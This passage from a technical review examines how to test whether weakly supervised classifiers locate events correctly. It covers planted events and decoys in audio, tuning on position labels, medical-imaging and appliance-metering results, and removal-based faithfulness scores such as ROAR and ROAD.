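where n is a background and f is a pattern that is zero outside one stretch of time. The user chooses a background and a pattern for each class, and the package returns the series together with a record of where each pattern lies. It then scores a readout against that record, using average precision, the pointing game and several other measures. In Baer's example, each series has 100 steps of random noise. One class contains a smooth pulse and the other an oscillation, each 30 steps long and at a random position. There are 200 series for training and 50 for testing.

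Suppose we adapt this example to a presence task, with an oscillation of amplitude 3 in the positive series and only noise in the negative ones. The example also standardises the data, which creates a shortcut if it rescales each series separately to a variance of 1. The noise has variance 1 and the oscillation adds 4.5 over 30% of the series, so a positive series has a variance of 1 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 2.35. Dividing by the square root of 2.35 shrinks the noise in positive series to a standard deviation of 0.65, while in negative series it stays at 1. Any stretch of background then reveals the label, and a classifier can do well without using the oscillation. Baer warns more generally that high accuracy doesn't suggest that a classifier relies on the planted pattern if something else in the data also distinguishes the classes.

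The first decision is whether to train on planted events. To test an existing classifier, we plant events only in new test windows and run the classifier on them without retraining it. Training a new classifier on windows with planted events tests the training method instead, and the result may not apply to the existing classifier.

The best backgrounds are real negative windows from the same source as the data of interest. We choose at random which of them receive an event, so that scenes such as parks and kitchens are equally common in windows with and without an event. The package accepts custom generators, which can supply real recordings in place of artificial noise. Some windows may contain unlabelled events, such as a real bark, and a readout that finds one would be marked wrong. *Towards Event-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) describes a dataset whose creators first searched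 the background recordings for a related reason, to avoid adding sounds that were already there.

The events should come from clean recordings. We need to divide those recordings between training and test sets before mixing, because otherwise a classifier may recognise a particular recording instead of barking in general. *Misophonia Trigger Sound Detection on Synthetic Soundscapes Using a Hybrid Model* (2026) follows this practice, and varies the events by taking random excerpts and shifting their pitch by up to three semitones.

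Trimming the inserted recording also matters because, as *Auto-AEG* (2026) points out, the time of insertion is exact but the extent of the sound inside the recording is only approximate. If a 0.8-second bark has 0.1 seconds of silence on either side, the labeled stretch is 1.0 second long, and a readout that marks exactly the bark gets an IoU of only 0.8. *Recomposer* (2025), a system for editing sound, used a classifier to find short events and then adjusted their boundaries by comparing their energy with the noise floor.

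Planted events should be placed at random positions, independent of the background, the class and the loudness. Their strength should range from obvious to barely detectable, and their length should cover the range of natural events. Reporting results separately for each strength helps, because a readout that works only when the event is much louder than everything else may be responding to loudness, as in the watermark study.

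A decoy is a sound other than the event, such as a door slam, inserted by the same procedure and with the same range of lengths, strengths and positions. We put decoys in both positive and negative windows, with an extra one in each negative window so that both kinds of window have the same number of insertions. Then neither extra energy nor traces of editing predict the label. Decoys also make the readout's task harder, because in a window with one bark and one equally prominent door slam, a readout that marks any inserted sound will win the pointing game only about half the time. In *xaitimesynth*, the decoys should be part of the background, so that the recorded position covers only the event.

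Editing can leave clicks at the edges, a change in background hiss or a missing band of high frequencies. Short fades at both ends reduce the clicks. To check for the rest, we can insert stretches of ordinary background into negative windows by the same procedure. The classifier should score these windows no higher than untouched ones. We can also train a second classifier to tell the edited windows from the untouched ones. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the procedure leaves a detectable difference.

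Planting also allows an exact comparison that natural data can't, because we still have each window without the event. If the classifier responds to the bark, its score should rise when we add the bark and rise much less when we add a decoy. The readout is worth scoring only after this check. The results should include events that the classifier missed, either as failures or as a separate count.

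### What planted events can't show

Good results on planted events show that a classifier and its readout can find an event when the surroundings carry no information about it. With natural events, the surroundings often do carry information. A network that locates planted barks perfectly may still have learned from natural clips to treat park sounds as evidence of a dog. Karjauv's images of geometric figures have the same limit. A planted shortcut shows how the network treats that shortcut, but not which shortcuts the natural data contain.

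Planted events also sound different from natural ones. A real bark echoes in the room where the dog is, fades gradually and may be half hidden by traffic, whereas a planted one often has a clean start and the acoustics of another place. *Recomposer* makes no attempt to match events to backgrounds, and some of the mixtures are plainly incongruous. An event that doesn't fit its surroundings may be easier to locate than a natural one. For this reason, Dumpis and Virtanen call for tests on real recordings and fainter sounds.

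Poor results are easier to generalise, since a readout that misplaces a clear bark in a quiet room is unlikely to do better with a faint one in traffic. But a classifier trained on natural recordings may also fail on planted barks because they sound unnatural. *Towards Event-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification* separated the effect of mixing from the effect of unfamiliar events by testing with some kinds of event that were present in training and others that were not. If a classifier fails on familiar events too, the mixing is probably part of the problem.

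We can also compare the classifier's window scores for planted barks with its scores for natural clips labelled "dog", which requires no position labels. If the planted barks score much lower, they are a poor substitute for natural ones. Similar scores suggest that they are a good substitute but don't prove it, because the classifier may have scored the natural clips by recognising the park.

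## Scores against position labels kept out of training

Natural photographs and recordings avoid the need to plant artificial events, but someone has to mark where the real ones are. In the studies below, researchers trained classifiers on window-level labels and kept position labels for scoring. The results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Some researchers also used position labels to choose their settings, which can make weak supervision look more successful than it is.

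### How tuning on boxes hid a lack of progress

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers reported steady gains over CAM on photographs. The best published score rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, the set of bird pictures, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Most newer methods tried to stop classifiers from relying on the most distinctive part of an object. Some hid random patches of the training images, and others erased the highest-scoring region so the network had to use other parts of the image.

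Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) retested five of these methods in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, an extended version of their paper on ducks and water. They had several reasons to doubt the gains. The published scores mixed classification with localisation, so a better classifier could raise them without locating objects any better. Thresholds also differed between papers, and a method that spreads its scores more evenly gets larger boxes from the same threshold, even if it ranks the pixels no better. The papers had used varying amounts of position information for tuning. One team chose its threshold after "observing a few qualitative results", and others compared settings on the test images.

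The effect of tuning on position labels is easy to overlook, because the network never trains on them. Suppose we train 30 networks with different settings to label clips "dog" or "no dog", and all of them reach the same accuracy. Some give their highest score at the bark and others at birdsong. If we then use clips with marked barks to pick the network that locates them best, we make a choice that we couldn't make from the clip labels alone. This choice can matter a lot. If localisation scores vary between settings like draws from a normal distribution, the best of 30 is about two standard deviations above the average.

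Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of position labels for tuning: 10 images per class on ImageNet, about 5 on CUB and 25 on OpenImages, a set of everyday photographs. They trained 30 versions of each method with random settings, picked the best on these images and scored it on separate ones. The ImageNet score is the percentage of images whose predicted box reaches the required IoU, averaged over thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The CUB and OpenImages scores are average precision over pixels. All values are averages over three network architectures.

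| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix, the best of the five newer methods | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| ACoL, the worst of the five | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Network trained on the tuning images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Centre of the image | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

None of the five methods beat CAM on average. The method that hides random patches raised classification accuracy by 2.8 points over CAM but lowered localisation by 1.4, so some of the earlier gains may have come from better classification. CAM also did better than the attribution methods tested. On OpenImages, integrated gradients scored 57.5 and plain gradients 54.8.

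For photographs with one main object, training a network directly on the tuning images and their position labels worked better than using those labels to tune any of the weakly supervised methods. One labelled image per class was enough to beat CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three were enough on ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favours the directly trained network, which only had to separate foreground from background. Every CUB picture shows a bird, so one image from each of 200 species gives the network 200 examples of the same task. In a recording with several kinds of sound, a network trained this way would not distinguish one kind from another.

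CAM's lead over the centre of the image is good evidence that classifiers learn something about position, but that lead depends on tuning. With randomly chosen settings, which is roughly what someone without position labels would have, CAM scored 45.0 for boxes on CUB, while the centre of the image scored 54.4.

### Tuning on boxes drawn by software

In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues proposed tuning on pseudo-boxes, which existing software draws without manual annotation. Their first two sources of boxes were selective search, which groups similar neighbouring regions, and a region proposal network, which suggests where objects of any kind may be. From each, they kept the top fifth of the boxes by score, discarded those that missed the peak of a trained classifier's CAM map, and took the best remaining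 box. The third source was a map from CLIP. They thresholded this map and drew a box round the largest region.

The table gives the percentage of CUB test images on which the final box had an IoU of at least 0.5, when both the network's settings and the threshold were chosen using the boxes in the first column. SAT is a transformer-based method from 2023.

| Boxes used for tuning | Their mean IoU with the true boxes | CAM | SAT |
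|---|---|---|---|
| True boxes | 1.00 | 69.2 | 90.9 |
| Region proposals | 0.71 | 68.9 | 91.7 |
| CLIP | 0.69 | 68.0 | 89.9 |
| Selective search | 0.40 | 22.8 | 28.0 |

Rough boxes were good enough unless they were very rough. Selective search lowered scores mostly because it led to a poor threshold. When the threshold was set from the true test boxes instead, CAM recovered to 61.2%.

Choosing a network by its classification accuracy gave worse localisation than choosing it on true boxes, but it's unclear how much worse. For CAM on CUB, the supplement gives both 67.0% and 33.0% for a network chosen by accuracy, compared with about 70% for one chosen on true boxes.

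Pseudo-boxes still involve some position supervision. Region proposal networks normally learn from hand-drawn boxes, although CLIP learned from captions and did nearly as well. Filtering by the CAM peak is also circular, because if the CAM peaks on water instead of the duck, the filter keeps boxes that contain water. For sound, the same approach would need software that can mark any distinct sound in a recording.

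These results also update the earlier finding of no progress. SAT's lead over CAM on CUB is far too large to be noise, but CAM ran on an older convolutional network, so much of the lead may come from SAT's transformer. On ImageNet, the gain since 2016 was only about 6 points. The 90% figures also come from a lenient measure, which counts any IoU above 0.5 as a full success. SAT's mean IoU on CUB was about 0.73, and Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting mean IoU as well.

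### Medical images

Hospitals usually have a diagnosis for each scan but no outline of the disease, so medical researchers often train on window-level labels and show doctors the resulting saliency maps. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared such maps for chest X-rays with regions that radiologists had marked. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that, on 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference region 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the region 88.8% of the time.

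The convolutional network did worse on X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, at 32.7%. It located enlarged hearts 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training images. But the heart is large and in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so guessing the same position every time might also do well.

Studies of tissue slides allow a closer comparison of window-level and frame-level accuracy. The slide is the window, and the small patches that software cuts it into are the frames. In *Sm*, Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2024) trained ten networks to detect cancer in lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16 and compared the patch scores with outlines of the tumours. For most networks, these scores were attention weights. The table gives the AUC for six of the ten networks.

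| Network | AUC, slides | AUC, patches |
|---|---|---|
| CAMIL | 0.984 | 0.742 |
| DFTD-MIL | 0.983 | 0.884 |
| SmAP | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| TransMIL | 0.973 | 0.781 |
| Attention pooling (Ilse et al.) | 0.956 | 0.819 |
| GTP | 0.748 | 0.442 |

Eight of the ten networks had slide AUCs between 0.947 and 0.984, but their patch AUCs ranged from 0.742 to 0.960. The network with the best slide score, CAMIL, had the worst patch score of the eight. Castro-Macías and colleagues suggest this is because CAMIL uses information from neighbouring patches to label the slide, but the attention weights used to score its patches don't include that information.

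Their own network, SmAP, is attention pooling with an added smoothing step. It replaces the patch features uᵢ with smoothed ones, gᵢ, that minimise

α × ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ|² + (1 − α) × Σᵢ |uᵢ − gᵢ|²

where Aᵢⱼ is positive for neighbouring patches and zero otherwise. The first term penalises differences between neighbours, and the second keeps the result close to the original. Smoothing the features raised the patch AUC from 0.819 to 0.960. Smoothing the finished attention scores instead left it at 0.819, so the gain did not come from simply tidying the map. On head scans, where the frames are slices, smoothing the features made no clear difference.

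A model can have a fair patch AUC and still produce a poor map when few patches contain cancer. TransMIL's patch AUC was 0.781, but its F1 was 0.127.

The results for attention pooling also vary between datasets. Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025), in *SGPMIL*, used features from a network pretrained on pathology images. On CAMELYON16, attention pooling reached a patch AUC of 0.910 and TransMIL reached 0.803. On BRACS, a set of breast-tissue slides labelled benign, atypical or malignant, attention pooling scored 0.560, which Lolos and colleagues describe as chance level, and TransMIL scored 0.852. Their own method, which learns a probability distribution over the attention weights, scored 0.979 on CAMELYON16 and 0.899 on BRACS. Good localisation on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the same method will localise well on another.

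### Position cues in CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of slices, so the position to recover is how far along the stack the injury lies. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, trained networks to detect bleeding in the head, blood clots in the lungs and injuries in the abdomen. Their three datasets contain over four million expert-labelled slices. They chose every setting using only scan-level labels, so their results are what someone without position labels would get. They measured slice AUC within each positive scan and averaged over scans.

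| Method | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, AUC for scans | 0.919 | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Attention pooling, AUC for slices | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 |
| Fixed bell curve over the middle slices | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 |
| Attention with Normal Guidance, AUC for slices | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.663 |
| Network trained on slice labels | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.717 |

Ordinary attention located injuries less well than a curve that ignores the image. The head scans are the clearest case of good recognition with mediocre localisation. In the chest and abdomen, the networks weren't good at recognising the condition either, so their poor localisation is less surprising. Max pooling had the largest gap between recognition and localisation on head scans, with an AUC of 0.888 for scans and 0.286 for slices, which means its readout tended to rank slices without bleeding above slices with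 it.

Normal Guidance encourages the attention weights to form a single smooth peak, which can move from scan to scan. At each training step, Harvey and colleagues compute the mean and variance of the slice number under the current weights, then penalise the weights for differing from a normal curve with that mean and variance. The resulting weights scored better than the fixed curve in all three datasets, so they do depend on the image in a useful way.

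Part of the improvement may still come from a preference for the middle. If the weights start out nearly equal, their mean position is the middle slice, so the penalty initially pulls them towards the centre. This pull can only work if a slice's features reveal roughly where it is, because attention pooling scores each slice by its own features. Harvey and colleagues also tested the penalty on artificial data whose features don't reveal position. The AUC was 0.541 with the penalty and 0.546 without it, while the ideal classifier reached 0.884.

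There is direct evidence that the features of real slices reveal position. To estimate the best possible scan-level score, Harvey and colleagues used expert labels to average the features of only the injured slices in each positive scan. For negative scans, they first averaged all the slices. Scans have darker slices at both ends, so the negative averages included dark slices and the positive ones mostly didn't. A classifier could then separate the two groups almost perfectly by darkness, without detecting any injury. They removed this shortcut by averaging only the slices in each negative scan that matched the positions of the injured slices in a randomly chosen positive scan. The shortcut arose in a calculation that used position labels, and there is no evidence that the weakly trained networks used it. But any method that selects different parts of positive and negative windows could create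 the same problem.

### Finding appliances in household electricity data

An electricity supplier may know that a household owns a dishwasher but not when it runs. *Few Labels are all you need* (Petralia, Boniol and colleagues, 2025) introduces CamAL, which uses a household's total consumption to find when an appliance is on. Its networks learn to tell whether an appliance such as a kettle was on at some point in a window of 510 readings, or 8.5 hours at one reading a minute. CamAL then averages the CAMs of five networks with different filter widths and combines the average with the meter signal to mark when the kettle was on.

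Petralia and colleagues scored these times against readings from meters on the individual appliances, in houses left out of training. Frame-level F1 was 0.89 for electric showers, 0.70 and 0.76 for kettles in two datasets, and 0.74 for electric cars. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 for dishwashers, and was only 0.13 and 0.16 for microwaves and 0.04 and 0.14 for washing machines. The average over the 11 cases is 0.44, although the paper gives 0.38. An earlier weakly supervised network did much worse in nearly all 11 cases.

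Networks trained on a label for every reading did better than CamAL when they had all the labels. To match CamAL, they needed on average 144 times as many labels but only about 28% as many windows, because each window supplies 510 such labels. Needing fewer labels is an advantage for weak supervision if each label is expensive, but once a meter is on the appliance, it labels every reading automatically.

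The best length for the training windows depended on the appliance. Scores for kettles and microwaves were highest with one label every 6 or 12 hours, while larger appliances scored better with longer windows. Most households in these datasets use a kettle every day, so a window of one or two days almost always includes kettle use. In one dataset, every two-day window contained a kettle or microwave event, so CamAL couldn't train. This agrees with the theoretical result that labels contain no information about position when every window is positive. Petralia and colleagues expect window length to matter much less when the data include enough households that don't own the appliance.

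CamAL was also trained with one label per household, taken from a questionnaire about which appliances people owned. Each household's data was cut into windows, and every window was given the household's label. Many windows labeled "dishwasher" therefore contain no dishwasher use, but windows from homes without a dishwasher are always labeled correctly. Doran and Ray's theorem allows this kind of error, in which only positive labels can be wrong. On one public dataset, CamAL did better with these labels than with window labels from 39 homes, perhaps partly because far more households had answered the questionnaire.

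Among the 11 cases, those with detection accuracy above 0.9 also had a localisation F1 above 0.7. Petralia and colleagues suggest using detection accuracy as a proxy for localisation when there are no position labels, but 11 cases is a small sample, and the slides and scans above are clear exceptions. The two measures also diverged when the number of networks changed. Adding networks barely changed detection, while localisation peaked at four or five. If this result guided the choice of five as CamAL's default, position labels helped to tune CamAL even though no network was trained on them.

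Removing the step that combines the map with the meter signal also lowered F1 on one dataset from 0.336 to 0.165, mostly because of false alarms. The published formula doesn't explain this drop. It multiplies the map by the reading, applies a sigmoid and marks values of at least 0.5. A sigmoid is at least 0.5 whenever its input is zero or more, so multiplying by a positive reading can't change which times are marked. The software may process the signal in a way the formula leaves out.

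### Explanations of audio classifiers

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tested a readout that needs only the classifier's output, so it works on any audio classifier. They divided each clip into 0.1-second segments and made 3,000 altered copies, replacing random groups of segments with silence or noise. They then fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's score from the list of replaced segments. Each segment's importance in that model is its frame score.

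Bolaños and colleagues tested a classifier that detected the word "little" in recorded speech. It labelled 82% of clips correctly, and the readout's AUC for the position of the word was almost 1.0. Another classifier counted kick-drum hits in sequences of ten drum sounds and was right 97% of the time. Its readout's AUC was also close to 1.0, but only when the target was the first quarter of a second of each kick, which contains most of the energy. When the target was the whole kick, the AUC was lower because the readout missed the nearly silent tail. The researchers also tested speech, music and dogs in Audio Set, where every version of the readout was well above chance.

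These scores cover only clips that contained the event and that the classifier labelled correctly. For Audio Set, Bolaños and colleagues kept only the half with the highest scores. Each task had between 44 and 71 such clips. They argue that a misclassified clip is a bad test of the readout because the classifier may have used something outside the event, which would make an accurate readout look wrong. But the classifier can also use context to label a clip correctly, and, as in Dumpis and Virtanen's experiment, leaving out missed events makes the combined system look better than it is. Bolaños and colleagues also compared versions of the readout on these same clips, so the best version's score is probably a little high.

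The ranking was different for faithfulness, measured as the drop in the classifier's score after the most important segments were masked. On the drum task, a version based on Shapley values ranked first for faithfulness and last for localisation.

In a further experiment, coughs were added to all the "happy" recordings in a set of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it had learned to use the cough. The readout located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. Even without position labels, a person who saw high frame scores on the coughs would notice the shortcut, because coughs are unrelated to the label.

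### Labels for the species and labels for the photograph

How the window-level labels were collected can also affect localisation. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained networks to detect 112 attributes of birds, such as a curved beak or a red wing, and compared two sets of labels for the same photographs. In one set, an annotator judged each photograph separately. In the other, which most researchers use, every photograph of a species gets the same labels, decided by majority vote, so a photograph can have a label for leg colour even if the legs are out of sight. The two sets agree on about 82% of the labels, and neither includes positions.

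Each attribute's score came from the best-matching patch of the image, and each patch's match depended only on pixels within a 33 by 33 square. This avoids the problem of information moving between frames. Saralajew and colleagues counted a peak as correct if its distance from the marked position of the corresponding body part was within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

With species labels, the peak was correct for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. With photograph labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. This is probably because the head identifies the species, and the species determines all the labels, so a head patch can predict the colour of the wing or tail as well as a wing or tail patch can. Photograph labels weaken this link because they vary within a species.

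Even with photograph labels, the peak was correct for only 8% of tail attributes and 4% of leg attributes. A circle of the permitted size covers about 14% of a square box, so a random point would do at least as well unless the parts lie near the edge. In a stricter test by Saralajew and colleagues, the peak was closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute in 56.9% of cases with photograph labels and 51.9% with species labels. Guessing would give about 50%.

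Attribute accuracy ranked the networks in the opposite order, at 90.4% with species labels and 74.8% with photograph labels. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they use different labels as the correct answers. But anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one that more often marked the head for attributes of the body.

### Window-level and localisation scores side by side

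The measures differ between datasets, so the localisation scores below are not a ranking. The last column covers position labels used to choose settings, not those used for the final score.

| Data and method | Training labels | Window-level score | Localisation score | Position labels used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CAM | object class | 70.7% correct | 62.4% of boxes | 10,000 images |
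| CUB, CAM | species | 64.1% correct | average precision 70.8% | 1,000 images |
| OpenImages, CAM | object class | 67.2% correct | average precision 60.5% | 2,500 images |
| CAMELYON16, SmAP | cancer in slide | AUC 0.976 | AUC 0.960 | none reported |
| CAMELYON16, CAMIL | cancer in slide | AUC 0.984 | AUC 0.742 | none reported |
| Head CT, attention pooling | bleeding in scan | AUC 0.919 | AUC 0.736 | none |
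| Chest CT, attention pooling | clot in scan | AUC 0.664 | AUC 0.558 | none |
| Abdomen CT, attention pooling | injury in scan | AUC 0.639 | AUC 0.526 | none |
| Household meters, CamAL | appliance on in window | plotted only | F1 from 0.04 to 0.89 | possibly, for the number of networks |
| The word "little", masking | word in clip | 82% correct | AUC near 1.0 | the 50 scored clips, to compare readouts |
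| Bird attributes, local patches | one set per species | 90.4% correct | head 80%, body 18% | none |
| Bird attributes, local patches | one set per photograph | 74.8% correct | head 59%, body 46% | none |

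## Tests that change the input and need no position labels

Most people who train on window-level labels have no clips with marked event positions for scoring a readout, but they can still change a clip and record how the classifier's score changes. They can remove frames, move the recording within the window, or slide the window along a longer recording. If silencing the stretch from 6.0 to 6.8 seconds lowers the "dog" score and silencing other stretches doesn't, the classifier depends on the input in that stretch. These experiments measure faithfulness rather than localisation accuracy, so if the classifier uses the rattle of a collar, they will locate the rattle.

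### Removing frames and keeping frames

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two curves for checking a readout on photographs. For the deletion curve, we remove frames in order, starting with the one the readout scores highest, and record the class probability after each step. A small area under this curve is good because it means the probability dropped quickly. For the insertion curve, we start from an empty or blurred input and add frames in the same order. Here a large area is good because it means the probability rose quickly.

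The degradation score compares two orders of removal. Let P_high(i) be the probability after we remove the i highest-scoring frames and P_low(i) the probability after we remove the i lowest-scoring ones. If we remove m frames in all,

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ [P_low(i) − P_high(i)],  i = 1, …, m

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is zero if the order makes no difference, and negative if removing the low-scoring frames does more damage.

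Suppose the bark fills 8 of 100 frames, the readout ranks those 8 first, and the classifier's probability equals the share of the bark that is still intact. Removing frames from the top of the ranking lowers the probability to 7/8, then 6/8, and so on down to 0, where it stays, so its average over 100 steps is 0.035. The insertion curve averages 0.965. Removing frames from the bottom leaves the probability at 1 for the first 92 steps, and the degradation score over all 100 frames is 0.92. If we stop after 8 frames, the score is 0.56, although the readout is the same. Degradation scores are therefore comparable only when the number of frames removed, m, is the same.

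Scores from removing frames also depend on how much of the event the classifier needs. If one frame of an eight-frame bark is enough, the probability stays at 1 until the eighth frame is removed, and the score over the 8 frames falls to 0.125 even though the readout ranks them perfectly. In a clip with two barks, removing either one alone may not change the probability.

Two measurements are often enough to test a readout that marks a stretch of the clip. Suppose the clip scores 0.95. If replacing the marked stretch with background lowers the score to 0.05, the classifier needs that stretch. If replacing everything else leaves the score at 0.93, the classifier needs little besides that stretch.

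Petsiuk and colleagues considered it an advantage that these tests ignore human opinion about where the object is, since a network may label a photograph "car" because of the road. This is also the tests' main limitation for anyone who wants to locate the car.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing part of a window means putting something else there, and the classifier may respond to the replacement. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike its training data.

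The replacement can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that an oval patch of a photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon, so they inserted pixels into a blurred picture instead. For deletion they used constant grey, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for the insertion score and found that black inputs without content could produce high confidence.

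The choice of fill can change which readout scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs and many fills, including noise, constants and local averages. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed with the fill. The same problem arises for a linear classifier with output Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Replacing xᵢ with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking of inputs is by wᵢxᵢ, which is what integrated gradients with a zero baseline computes. Adding random noise to xᵢ changes the output by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so the best ranking depends only on the weights.

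Rankings by insertion score were much more stable, but the reason is not reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the pictures were still far from natural, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly natural. Picard and colleagues argue that the insertion score mostly rewards maps that quickly make the picture look normal again.

None of the existing fills that were tested both removed information well and kept the pictures natural. Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, didn't solve the problem either, possibly because a model good enough to make the gap look natural may also restore the object. Optimising a new fill for each network so that the network's last feature layer was close to zero improved the trade-off but didn't eliminate it.

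Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how concentrated a map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to sharp maps and insertion to spread-out ones. *TimeREISE* (2022), which applied both scores to time series with mean values as the fill, instead found spiky gradient maps better suited to insertion. Two readouts may therefore differ on either score only because one is more concentrated than the other.

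### Retraining and gentler removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures its accuracy. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, 4 of them informative, they removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

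In ROAR tests on photographs, using plain gradients or integrated gradients to choose which pixels to remove did no better than choosing them at random. Using the mean square or the variance of the gradients across many noisy copies of each photograph did much better.

ROAR tests whether the removed frames contained information that a new network couldn't find elsewhere, not whether the original classifier used those frames. Suppose the original classifier used the bark and a faithful readout marks it. After we delete every bark, a new network can learn to predict "dog" from birdsong. Accuracy then barely falls, and ROAR gives the faithful readout a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR tests a different network and that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling.

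Retraining also allows the new network to learn from the pattern of removal. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues gave the example of a task where the label depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side, so the network can still infer the label. Presence labels can produce a similar leak. Silencing a good readout's top frames leaves one solid gap where the bark was in "dog" clips, but may leave scattered gaps in "no dog" clips, so a new network could predict the label from the pattern of gaps. Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by filling removed pixels so that the outline was hard to detect. With this fill, skipping retraining didn't change the results much and saved up to 99% of the computation.

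Even in this version, called ROAD, a map can score better because of its shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each CUB bird photograph without using a classifier to choose the pixels. The retrained network was right 71.0% of the time when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28.2% of the time when they removed one random rectangle of the same area.

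They then smoothed the attribution maps from several methods, using either a Gaussian blur or a filter that spreads each local maximum. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map, yet it improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons and the ROAD score in 154 of 162. The same bias could affect sound, where one silent gap of 0.8 seconds can hide a whole bark, while eight scattered gaps of 0.1 seconds leave most of it audible. A better removal score after smoothing therefore doesn't show that a readout has become more faithful.

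A gentler approach, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), first fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on windows with up to a share β of the frames removed at random, so that it gets used to small gaps. It then tests a readout by removing a random part of the readout's highest-scoring frames, but never more than a share β of the window. In a 100-frame window with β = 0.1, the limit is 10 frames, so a plan to remove half of a readout's 40 marked frames would remove 10 instead of 20. The random gaps in fine-tuning don't depend on any readout, so they cannot leak the label, and one copy serves for all comparisons.

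Zheng and colleagues tested the method by degrading readouts for images, text and time series by known amounts. Their score ranked the degraded readouts more accurately than earlier scores did. The ordinary removal score sometimes rated a completely random readout above one that matched the known explanation. The remaining weakness is that fine-tuning on gaps may teach the copy to use whatever is left, so the copy may depend on different frames from the original classifier.

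The remedy is simpler for sound, because recordings without the event are usually available. We can replace the marked stretch with background from a "no dog" clip recorded in a similar place, join the ends with short fades, and average the score over several backgrounds. The result is close to an ordinary clip, so the original classifier can score it without retraining. Swapping the same backgrounds into an unmarked stretch of equal length shows how much of the drop in score comes from the editing. But the backgrounds must not contain a shortcut. If birdsong raises the "dog" score, a park background with birdsong may keep the score high after the bark is gone.

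Even with these remedies, the scores aren't interchangeable, because ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion still rank the same methods differently (*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey).

### Fills that resemble one of the classes

The replacement values can also resemble one of the classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues point out that if a network associates zeros with a particular class, replacing important values with zeros may strengthen its prediction of that class. They cite an earlier benchmark of 16 ways to alter time series. On most datasets, none of the 16 changed the predicted label in more than about 60% of cases.

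This asymmetry is unavoidable with presence labels. In a positive window, any fill that removes the bark makes the window look like "no dog", which is what we want. A negative window has no bark to remove, so the "no dog" probability should stay high in either order, and the degradation score should be near zero however good the readout is.

To expose differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the mean score. For two classes,

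adjusted DS = mean DS − α × ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

where DS₁ and DS₀ are the class averages and α sets the strength of the penalty. In their example, one class scores 1 and the other 0. The mean is 0.5, and with α = 1 the adjusted score is 0. A perfect readout of a presence classifier could produce almost exactly these numbers, so the penalty would be misleading here. It is better to report the score for positive windows alone.

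### Removal scores against known positions

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, found little agreement between how well readouts located the event and how well they scored on removal. They tested this on artificial data where they knew the positions. The result is evidence against using removal scores in place of position labels.

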